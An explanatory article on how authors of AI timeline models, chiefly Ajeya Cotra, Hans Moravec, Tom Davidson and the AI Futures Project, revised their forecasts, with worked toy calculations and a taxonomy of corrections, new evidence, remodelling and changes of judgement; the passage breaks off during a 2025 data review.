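# How authors of AI timeline models have revised their own forecasts

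## What an AI timeline model is and what can change when it is revised

An AI timeline model estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Its author makes assumptions about how far present systems are from the milestone and how fast they are improving, and the model converts these into a probability for each future date. Such estimates are useful to people who must plan years ahead. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, told Daniel Filan in an interview that her employer mainly wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for arrival within 10 to 20 years. A near date would justify spending more money on AI risk and making more specific bets on which institutions and techniques would matter.

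Several authors have published a model and later publicly revised their forecasts. Cotra based her 2020 report on quantities from biology, chiefly the computing power of the human brain, and revised her forecast in 2022. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. The group moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026.

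Cotra's milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She defined this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. Because this definition doesn't specify what kind of program would have that effect, she estimated when developers could afford the computation to train a single model that would have it if copied and used everywhere. Transformative AI could arrive earlier than that date if several specialised models together had the same effect, or later if data and training environments ran short.

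### From a requirement to a date

In a toy model with invented figures, the largest AI system today took 10^26 arithmetical operations to train, and a transformative one would take 10^36. The gap is ten orders of magnitude, or ten factors of ten. If developers quadruple the computation they use for training each year, they close 0.602 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 4), and the whole gap takes 10 ÷ 0.602, or about 16.6 years.

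Developers also find better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The yearly reduction is called algorithmic progress. Modellers multiply training computation by the efficiency gained from better algorithms to get effective compute. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, effective compute in the toy model grows by a factor of 4 × 2.5 = 10 a year, and the gap closes in 10 years.

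The 2.5 is less certain than the 4. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes human-level AI as arriving when a rising line of available hardware meets a falling line of required hardware. How fast the second line falls depends on what researchers know, and he argues that nobody can chart knowledge the way they chart chip prices. He also expects researchers to switch to different methods, not just make today's more efficient. He concludes that such calculations cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that computation has historically grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he thinks forecasters should look at computation first.

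A modeller can instead base the requirement on what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates this measure to the horizon at which its authors judge that an AI could take over all of a developer's programming. That threshold is partly a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. Those horizons differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings. At the recent pace he cites, one doubling every four months, choosing the longer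 horizon makes the forecast date almost three and a half years later.

### Three dates from one model

Because modellers do not know their inputs exactly, they give each one a range and have a computer draw values from the ranges thousands of times. Each draw produces a date, and all the dates together form the distribution. The toy model can do this by hand. Let the gap be 8 orders with a probability of 45%, 10 orders with 15% and 12 orders with 40%. Let growth be tenfold a year with a probability of 60%, and fourfold with 40%, in case algorithmic progress stops. Multiplying the probabilities gives six possible outcomes:

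| Years to arrival | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27% | 9% | 24% | 18% | 6% | 16% |

The modal year, the most likely single year for arrival, is year 8. The median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, is year 12, since the chances up to year 10 add up to only 36%. The median-parameter date is the one the model gives when every input is set to its own median. Here those medians are 10 orders of magnitude and tenfold growth a year, which gives year 10.

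A modeller can accurately state the same forecast in three ways that give dates four years apart. Comparing last year's modal (most likely) year with this year's median will therefore show a delay even if the author has changed nothing. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes a similar mistake by several newspapers, which had compared the group's old modal year with its new median-parameter date. Authors can reduce this confusion by publishing more of the probability distribution. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's review of Cotra's 2020 report, gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

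A model's output is not necessarily its author's own forecast. Forecasters adjust for things the model leaves out, and the AI Futures Project calls the adjusted figure its "all-things-considered" forecast. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, a co-author of the group's models, gave a median for an Automated Coder, an AI able to replace a developer's entire programming staff, that was about a year and a half later than the model's. But his median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A few weeks before, Kokotajlo had kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. Cotra told Filan that she thought the uncertainty outside her model was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it, where the estimate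 of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

An author can revise their overall forecast without changing the model, or rebuild the model and keep the same overall forecast.

### Five kinds of revision

The plain version of the toy model has ten orders of magnitude to cover at tenfold growth a year, so it forecasts arrival in 10 years. Its requirement of 10^36 is partly a guess. The modeller estimated what it would take to train a system the size of a human brain, then multiplied by 100 because engineers usually build less efficiently than evolution does. (Cotra reasoned similarly, but settled on a model ten times the size of her best guess for the brain.) A year later, the same modeller changes the forecast to 8 years from the original starting point. The table gives five different histories that could lie behind this revision.

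| Kind of revision | What the modeller changed | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Today's effective compute had a typing mistake in it and was 100 times too low, so the gap is 8 orders | 8 |
| New evidence | Fresh measurements show effective compute growing about 18-fold a year | 8 |
| Remodelling | AI now speeds up AI research: each order closed adds 5% to the original speed | 8.1 |
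| Redefinition | The milestone is a weaker system, 8 orders away | 8 |
| Change of judgement | The modeller no longer believes in the factor of 100 for clumsy engineering | 8 |

In the remodelling row, the new speed is 1 + 0.05*x* orders of magnitude a year, where *x* is the number closed so far. Integrating 1/(1 + 0.05*x*) from *x* = 0 to *x* = 10 gives a time of ln(1.5) ÷ 0.05, or 8.1 years.

Only the typing mistake was an error in the ordinary sense. The modeller who took in new measurements may have done everything right both times, and the one who redefined the milestone has not changed any belief about the future. Delays can also have different causes. The toy model's date would move from 10 years away to 16.6 if evidence showed that growth is fourfold, not tenfold, and it would move by the same amount if somebody discovered that the starting value had been overstated by 6.6 orders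 of magnitude. A reader needs the inputs before and after, and the author's reason for each change, to tell these cases apart.

Revisions usually combine several kinds of change. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its explanation of the difference included a programming bug, measured progress that was slower than the old inputs had implied, and a new treatment of the computation that researchers need for experiments. Some changes are hard to classify. The older model had inadvertently assumed that software improvements never become harder to find. The authors wrote that they had "now fixed it", which presents the change as a correction, but the fix also changed the model's structure.

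A change of judgement can leave almost no record. Lifland moved his median for AI at the level of top experts from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. In the AI Futures Project's later history of its forecasts, he writes that he forgets why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AI sooner.

### Hans Moravec's dates

Forecasters were revising calculations of this kind long before Cotra. A standard example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who is usually said to have forecast in 1988 that human-level machines would arrive in 2010, and to have moved the date to 2040 in 1999. This account is right about the later forecast. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being" by 2040.

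The first half is doubtful. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted under Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Those dates are for hardware. Moravec also believed that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038, according to the book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted. Three years later, *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) placed robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040. Comparing the two forecasts for robots gives a slip of about two years, rather than the famous thirty.

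In November 1999, a member of an internet mailing list wrote that Moravec had pushed his forecast for AI back by ten to thirty years in about a decade. Brian Atkins (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, replied that computing power capable of human-level AI is not the same as machines that have it. The dispute is not fully settled. Christiano reads *Mind Children* as expecting transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars, which would imply a real delay of a decade or more. Yudkowsky, who wrote a fictional Moravec who forecast strong AI for 2010 "or thereabouts", thought the real Moravec might have changed his argument after watching ten years go by.

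*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes larger changes, most of them before 1988. Moravec recalls that in 1974 he put the brain at about one trillion operations a second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a computer in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s no such project was in sight, and he changed his estimate to about 20 years, provided that somebody matched the effort of the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely. He raised the requirement to ten trillion operations a second and asked when a $10,000 computer would supply them, which gave 2020 or 2030. (He seems to have misremembered the price, which the book puts at $1,000.) The budget had fallen from billions of dollars to $10,000, more than five orders of magnitude. By his own chart, transistors were then getting 100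 times cheaper every decade, so the smaller budget alone delayed the date by at least 25 years. The date moved mostly because he had learned that large-scale funding was unlikely.

Moravec changed two inputs between his 1988 book and its 1999 successor, *Robot*, and their effects on his forecast cancelled out. In the first book, he had measured the computing power of the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain by counting neurons. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and this raised the requirement tenfold to 100 trillion operations a second. Meanwhile, the cost of computing had begun to fall faster. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives doubling times for computing power of two years up to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. He therefore still expected a personal computer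 to meet the requirement by about 2030.

The faster doubling is new evidence. The switch from neurons to volume is harder to classify. Moravec defended it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), arguing that evolution can as easily choose two small neurons as one twice the size, since both options use the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. Because he offered an argument rather than a measurement, the switch is a change of judgement, although someone who thinks that counting neurons was never sound could fairly call it a correction. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, thought that the retina was a very uncertain guide. His own rough count of signals between columns of cells in the cortex came to a hundred times Moravec's new figure. At one doubling a year, a hundredfold difference shifts the forecast by less than seven years.

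In the same exchange, Moravec gave his own toy model, in which a researcher's computer runs 100 million instructions a second, human-level AI needs a million times more, and the price of computing halves every year. Full AI arrives in year 20, around 2018. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that closing the same millionfold gap would need "about 30 or 40 years" at the present pace. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, so 30 or 40 years fits the doubling times he had given for the 1980s and earlier, not the one-year figure he gave for the 1990s in the same article. The gap closes around 2018 or 2040, depending on which doubling time he used.

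## 2020 to 2022: the biological anchors report and Cotra's revision of it

Moravec asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap, but his calculation left out the work of finding a program to run on it. Cotra told Filan that forecasts in this tradition, which she also associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, tended to place human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought they were too early because they underestimated the search for a program. In machine learning, that search is training, in which a developer runs a network on a huge number of examples and keeps adjusting it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation the training would take and how soon anybody could pay for it.

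Cotra did most of the work on the report between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted the draft in September 2020. The date when training a transformative model becomes affordable comes before the arrival of transformative AI, since a developer must still build and train the model.

### What a transformative model would take to train

Cotra started with the computing power needed to run the model. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computing power by counting events at synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten arithmetic operations. This gave a central figure of 10^15 operations a second. Neurons might also do computation of their own, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each would have to do a great deal to change the total.

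Cotra then raised the figure by about two orders of magnitude to account for engineers' clumsiness, as in the toy model, and lowered it by one because a model could be less capable than a person and still transform the economy. The result was 10^16 operations per subjective second, where a subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in one second.

Next Cotra needed the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Typical networks in 2020 did between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they processed an input. She judged that a model would keep up with a person if it processed between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Synapses fire at about that rate, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second. Dividing 10^16 by the operations per parameter and the inputs per second gives between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She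 centred her estimate on about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

The formula for training is then:

Training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model; Cotra set α at about 0.8, mainly from measurements on language models. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of thinking each training example must cover. It is an assumption about how developers will have to train a system, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished system can do.

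A later reader quoted the report's median number of examples as 22 trillion. With that number and 10^16 operations per subjective second, a horizon of one second requires about 2 × 10^29 operations, one minute about 10^31, and one year about 7 × 10^36. Cotra's own estimates combine ranges instead of single values, and run from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to about 10^38 for long ones.

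Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Much useful work seems to need only short horizons. A developer could train a customer service model on transcripts of calls lasting a few minutes, and most of what the model must learn, such as grammatical English, it can learn from one word to the next. Companies were already selling programs that predicted a programmer's next line of code. But a transformative model might also need abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting many years, and her main candidate was efficient learning. To train a model to master an unfamiliar skill quickly, developers might need examples that each last as long as a person takes to learn such a skill.

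This uncertainty is why the neural network anchor appears three times among the report's six, at short, medium and long horizons. Each of the other three takes a different quantity from biology:

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement in 2020, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation a brain does while growing up | about 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, seconds to minutes per example | about 10^31 | 20% |
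| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, years per example | 10^33 to 10^34 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, hours per example | 10^34 to 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, months to years per example | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation done by all animal nervous systems in our ancestry | about 10^41 | 10% |
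| None of these | Every anchor is much too low | higher | 10% |

The weights of the first three rows add up to 35%, and the medium-horizon row raises the total to 65%, so the middle of her distribution lies in that row.

The human lifetime anchor needed the most adjustment. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 operations. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10^23 to train its language model GPT-3, which came out a month before Cotra finished most of her work. Taken at face value, the anchor implied that a training run only three times larger might transform the world economy. Cotra put the requirement about four orders of magnitude higher and gave the anchor her lowest weight.

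*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* questions whether a model that averages over guesses this far apart should narrow anyone's uncertainty much, though it adds that her claims were modest and that she tested how sensitive the result was to its inputs. Cotra similarly told Filan that people should have been very uncertain before her report and should still be after it. She thought the report's contribution was to the shape of that uncertainty. Many people had expected AI either any day now or in about 70 years, and she wanted to show how the cost of training could fall anywhere in between.

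### When somebody could afford it

Cotra used three trend lines to turn the requirement into dates. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of American GDP. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* later used the same ceiling, which it put at $233 billion for 2021. For hardware, she assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this number would double every 2.5 years.

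The third line was algorithmic progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or one halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower pace, usually quoted as one halving every 2.5 years, and 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on narrow tests like AlexNet's, but nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed for a model that did not exist yet. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before its total computation halved. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and expected many readers to change the number. She also assumed that each trend would eventually level off.

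A simplified calculation shows how the lines combine. It uses a single requirement of 3 × 10^34 operations, from the medium-horizon row. At 2020 prices, that training run would cost $3 × 10^17, about 1.3 million times the $233 billion ceiling. If hardware and algorithms each halve the cost every 2.5 years, together they cut it fourfold in that time. A 1.3-million-fold fall takes about ten such steps, or 25 years, so the run becomes affordable around 2045. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds about four years, which is why Cotra's uncertainty about the requirement spread her forecast over most of a century.

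The forecast depends as much on the trends assumed for computing prices and spending as on the anchors. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces some of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The superforecasters' median inputs give a median of about 2090. Most of the difference from Cotra's forecast arises because they expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending to grow more slowly than she did.

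Different sources give the 2020 report's median as 2050, 2052 or 2053. The later two years, including the 2052 that Astral Codex Ten reported, appear to be read directly from the model's curve, which reaches 10% in 2031 or 2032 and 50% in the early 2050s. The year 2050 is Cotra's own rounded figure. She called "~2050" a bottom line from the modelling exercise, alongside about a 15% chance by 2036, and said that both were close to what she believed overall. The gap of two or three years is therefore not a revision. She chose 2036 to test a 2016 claim by Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

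### The new forecast of August 2022

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra (2022), in *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, published a much earlier forecast:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | not among her headline figures | about 15% |
| Probability by 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Probability by 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |
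| Years in which the probability rises from 10% to 60% | about 2032 to 2064 | about 2026 to 2050 |

The 2020 column comes from Cotra's model, while the 2022 column is her overall forecast, which she did not present as the output of a new run. The comparison is still fair because she said that her model and her overall forecast had roughly agreed in 2020, but readers cannot reproduce the 2022 numbers by entering new inputs into a spreadsheet.

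The last row shows that Cotra's forecast became more concentrated, with half of her probability falling within a period of about 24 years, down from about 32. She used an earlier part of the distribution than the usual 25% to 75% interval because it matters more for decisions and is easier to think about. If she was wrong about most of the models that made her expect AI soon, her probability would climb very slowly from 60% to 75%.

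In a footnote, Cotra calculated how strong the revision was, using odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Her odds of arrival by 2036 rose from 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176, to 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.538, which is a factor of 3.05. By Bayes' rule, this is the right revision if everything she had learned was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The same calculation for 2050 gives (0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.5), or 1.5. She had become much more confident of arrival by 2036, but only a little more confident of arrival by 2050.

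Cotra described what she had learned as "observations and logical updates from thinking more". The changes she ranked highest were logical updates rather than observations.

### The changes, one by one

Cotra listed the changes that shortened her forecast in rough order of importance, without saying how many years each took off. The first was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting AI developers could build the AI scientists. In her simplified example, AI developers that speed up the field's work tenfold cut the time it needs to learn how to train an AI scientist from ten years to one.

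This is a partial redefinition. Cotra kept her definition of transformative AI but changed which model's training requirements she was estimating, because she had changed her mind about what would set off the transformation. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and she also thought that AI research needed shorter training horizons than other sciences.

Several readers doubted this step. One argued that Cotra treated human labour as the main bottleneck in AI research, when researchers also need large amounts of computation to test ideas, and AI researchers would need it too. Another accepted that automated search could find small improvements to existing algorithms but did not see why these would add up to an explosion. A third asked whether the ability to automate AI research was a "deep core of intelligence", a kind of sudden breakthrough that Cotra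 had said she did not expect. She replied to the third that coding models already helped researchers a little, and that she expected them to take over increasingly complex parts of the work, perhaps quite rapidly, but not all at once.

Her second change followed from the first. She had set her median effective horizon at several subjective hours because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that developers could train this ability with less computation than she had supposed. She rejected two apparent counterexamples. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but a person grasps such patterns almost at once, so the task is short. The game-playing program EfficientZero learned how a video game behaves from a couple of hours of play, but she thought a person would need only 15 to 60 seconds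 to understand it. She would have been more impressed by a model that had trained on many games and could then learn to play an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours.

Cotra no longer believed that the first transformative models needed the ability at all. Code is unusually good material for short-horizon training because there is a great deal of it and most of a programmer's reasoning shows up in the finished program, while a biologist's paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment. This was a change of judgement, and Cotra noted that her old prediction that cheap training for the ability would not appear had held up.

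The third change was a separate anchor, which Cotra called "GPT-N", for simply enlarging a language model to the size of a brain. She put significant weight on it. The short-horizon anchor had covered horizons from about one second to about a thousand seconds, with a median of around 30. A language model learns from examples worth about one second each, so training a brain-sized one would take some 30 times less computation than that median. Under the new anchor, developers could also add reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, as long as this needed far less data than the main training run. Cotra said she had thought of the GPT-N possibility in 2020 and that the lower bar had made it seem more important.

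Fourth, she wanted to model how research effort produces progress instead of extending past trends. In 2020 she had extrapolated spending, hardware and algorithms without, by her own account, putting much thought into it. Carl Shulman had suggested the new approach, and Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had worked it out in more detail. If AI products make money before transformative AI arrives, companies will invest more in chips and algorithms, and progress will speed up. AI systems that do part of the research would speed it up further. This too is remodelling, but unlike the lower bar, it brings the date forward without changing the final milestone.

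The fifth and sixth changes were new evidence, and Cotra gave little weight to either. Her 2020 model had included an 80% chance that developers could reach transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020 with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Deep learning had not "hit a wall" in the two years since, which modestly raised her confidence. Progress on some benchmarks had also been notably faster than forecasters predicted. Her model was of little use for such near-term questions, since nobody knows how well mice bred for coding over millennia would write code. She therefore took the surprise as some reason to move her date earlier, but was unsure by how much. A reader replied that most of the surprise came from two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, where researchers had combined simple and mostly familiar techniques with massive amounts of computation.

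### The one underestimate

The last item on the list was the only one that Cotra presented as an underestimate in her 2020 inputs. She had assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations, and she now thought the figure should have been nearly ten times higher, for three reasons. She had based her estimate on a chip whose successor, which appeared just after her report, gave roughly 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. She had used public rental prices, which were about 2.5 times what big companies paid. And she had assumed that training runs used about a third of a chip's theoretical speed, when about half had become achievable, which adds a factor of 1.5. The product, 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, is about 9.4. She didn't change the growth rate, so her projection of computation per dollar moved up without getting steeper.

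Under this report's taxonomy, the first two factors are corrections, because better information was available in 2020 or very soon after, and the third is partly new evidence about how engineers had improved. In the simplified calculation above, a starting value 9.4 times higher moves the affordable date from about 2045 to about 2041. Those four years are a large share of the ten-year shift, even though Cotra put this item at the bottom of her list. The calculation uses only one anchor, and the effects of the seven changes overlap, so it cannot show that she ranked them wrongly. It does suggest that a simple error in a starting value accounts for more of the revision than its place on the list implies.

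### Reasons for a later date

Cotra also gave reasons for moving the forecast later, which she judged a lot weaker than the reasons for moving it earlier. One came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed that it grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. Doubling a model's size therefore requires 100% more data, rather than the 74% more she had assumed, so a model the size of the brain takes more computation to train.

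A reader thought this had to be backwards, because developers could still train models the old way, so a more efficient method should only bring the date forward. Someone replied in the thread that the answer depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. With model size fixed, as in Cotra's report, using more data raises the cost of training, whereas a better method reaches a fixed level of performance sooner. The first reader understood the logic but still found it strange to trust a brain-based estimate so much that a more efficient way to improve models made the forecast later.

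In response to Chinchilla, another reader pointed out that brains cannot easily get more data, because an animal would have to live longer or take in information faster. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would otherwise need to be, and a smaller artificial network with plenty of data might match them. A different reader worried that data would run short, comparing an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text (a token is a word or part of one) with the report's median requirement of 22 trillion data points. Someone replied with a prediction that researchers would soon learn to use data more efficiently, now that it had become a bottleneck.

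Cotra's other reason was her mild surprise that companies had not done more to sell language models. She had in mind assistants that wrote emails and did simple shopping, or coding tools that people found more exciting than OpenAI's Codex. Either the models were less impressive than they had seemed to her, or turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had believed. One reader suggested a third explanation, that large companies were holding products back because they feared a public relations disaster.

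### How she presented the revision

Cotra called her post a catalogue of "fairly gradual changes" in her thinking over two years. Nothing in particular had prompted it, but it seemed a good time to take stock, and a couple of people had asked for her current views. She expected her numbers to keep changing and said that significant changes wouldn't surprise her. Most of the items she listed are arguments she had come to accept, and she credited several of them to conversations with Shulman, Christiano and Kokotajlo. Only the item on the price of computation looks like the correction of a mistake.

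Cotra ranked an incentive to update sluggishly first among the pressures pushing her towards too small a revision. If she changed her forecast a lot, people would think worse of her earlier reasoning, and if she held on to part of it, she might get credit if it turned out to be right. She suspected that she was making this calculation unconsciously.

Cotra also saw pressure toward earlier dates. Most people in her social circle expected AI soon, and this belief justified their decision, and hers, to devote their careers to AI risk. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although she thought nearly everyone outside the circle, including economists and machine learning researchers, would have called them too early. She admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been. She also spent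 most of her time imagining worlds in which AI develops quickly and hardly any imagining worlds in which it develops slowly.

These admissions are a reason not to treat the median of 2040 as a measurement, though they don't establish which way the forecast is biased or by how much. Cotra described putting numbers on timelines as "kind of insane" and said she most trusted a qualitative conclusion, that the world might change radically soon enough to matter for ordinary planning. The revision made little difference to her employer's grants, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI risk and lacked the staff to find and evaluate projects. She expected the revision mainly to make her less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety.

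### Objections to the numbers

Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the revision on another forum the day it came out, in a post titled *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked him to add the word "median" or the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think the world was safe until 2040. Stein-Perlman replied that he had removed "median" because the title was too long to display.

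Some readers found the shape of the distribution odd. The probability of transformative AI rose from 35% by 2036 to 50% by 2040, or 3.75 percentage points a year, but then rose by only one point a year until 2050. These figures imply a 23% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040 if it hasn't by 2036, but only a 20% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it hasn't by 2040. One reader thought that 20% was much too low.

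Cotra defended the general shape by arguing that spending on large training runs was rising quickly because it had started low. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on a run and would find it hard to keep increasing the amount. Growth in computation would slow, and the yearly probability would fall. The reply was that she could well be right about a slowdown, but unless she was fairly sure it would come around 2040, her uncertainty about the timing should smooth out the drop. This objection seems sound, and Cotra had said she was "not sure how this works out exactly".

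The figures for the early years were even stranger. They implied a 10% chance by 2026, only 5% more over the four years to 2030, and 20% more over the six years after that. Readers suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028, or cutting the figure for 2026 to 5%. Another thought a bump before 2026 could make sense if growth in computation was likely to reach its limits by then. Cotra conceded that the 10% now looked a bit too high and that she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, but warned that such intuitions could change from day to day. Her change of judgement involved no new evidence.

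Another reader pointed out that the 2020 report didn't try to model outside events that might halt normal AI research, and that governments might restrict a technology that took decisions out of human hands. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so regulators could control the computation on which the forecast was based. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that assumed no regulation would look poor in hindsight, even if its other inputs were good. Others replied that governments were unlikely to act in time.

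A reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithms halve the cost of training only every 2.5 years, having heard from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, that recent data suggested one year. The question attracted little attention. Another reader replied with the 16-month figure from Hernandez and Brown and quoted Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress, partly agreeing with them. None of the seven changes in her post directly revised this rate, although the fourth allowed for faster progress as research effort grew. In the simplified calculation, one halving a year would make the training run affordable in 2034 or 2035 instead of about 2045, if algorithms could keep improving at that pace. That shift is more than twice as large as the effect of the correction to hardware prices. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* would later identify the rate of algorithmic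 progress as the decisive misestimate.

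## 2023 to 2026: what later data showed about the biological anchors model

In her 2022 post, Cotra wanted to model how research effort produces progress instead of extending past trends. Tom Davidson published such a model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He kept Cotra's central assumption that some amount of computation would be enough to train the system with 2020 methods, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount. He also kept her probability distribution for the amount, but changed how quickly developers approach it.

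### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that matters a great deal to the economy to AI that can do nearly all mental work. He measured this as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could complete it within a year.

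Davidson's model calculates effective compute by multiplying software quality, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Cotra had drawn a trend line for each. Davidson instead used a type of economic model in which each grows only through investment, and discoveries get harder to find as the field advances. His central setting for software is that doubling research input gives 1.25 doublings of performance. As AI takes over research tasks, it adds to research input, so better AI speeds up progress, which leads to better AI.

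Davidson guessed that AI able to do all the tasks would need four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. If human investment steadily closed half an order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully, with more of its bottlenecks, lengthened this to about 12 years, and also letting AI do part of the research cut it to about five. When he ran the model thousands of times, drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges, the median was three years.

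Davidson's median year for AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same training requirements. He gave three reasons for the difference: companies would spend more on the largest training run than Cotra had allowed, AI would speed up research, and developers could use huge amounts of computation to run a model as well as to train it. None of these was a correction or a new measurement, so the revision is almost entirely remodelling.

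Other accounts put Davidson's date at 2040 rather than 2043, and both dates are right. His model gives 2040 when every input is set to his best guess, while 2043 is the median of many random draws.

Trent Kannegieter thought the new date was too early, and Davidson encouraged him to publish his review, which gave five separate arguments for extending the timelines. Kokotajlo argued for shorter ones. He suggested lowering the training requirement from Davidson's best guess of 10^36 operations to 3 × 10^29 and, optionally, doubling the returns to software research. The model's feedback loop then ran away in mid-2028, about when he had expected. Lowering the requirement by a factor of about 3 million could move the forecast by more than a decade, even with the same equations.

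### Crox's review

By 2025 there were five years of data to compare with the assumptions, and John Crox made the comparison using Epoch AI's measurements and its projections of what companies were planning to build. In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied Crox's findings to Cotra's report as well. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold. The largest discrepancy was in algorithmic efficiency, which had grown 3-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

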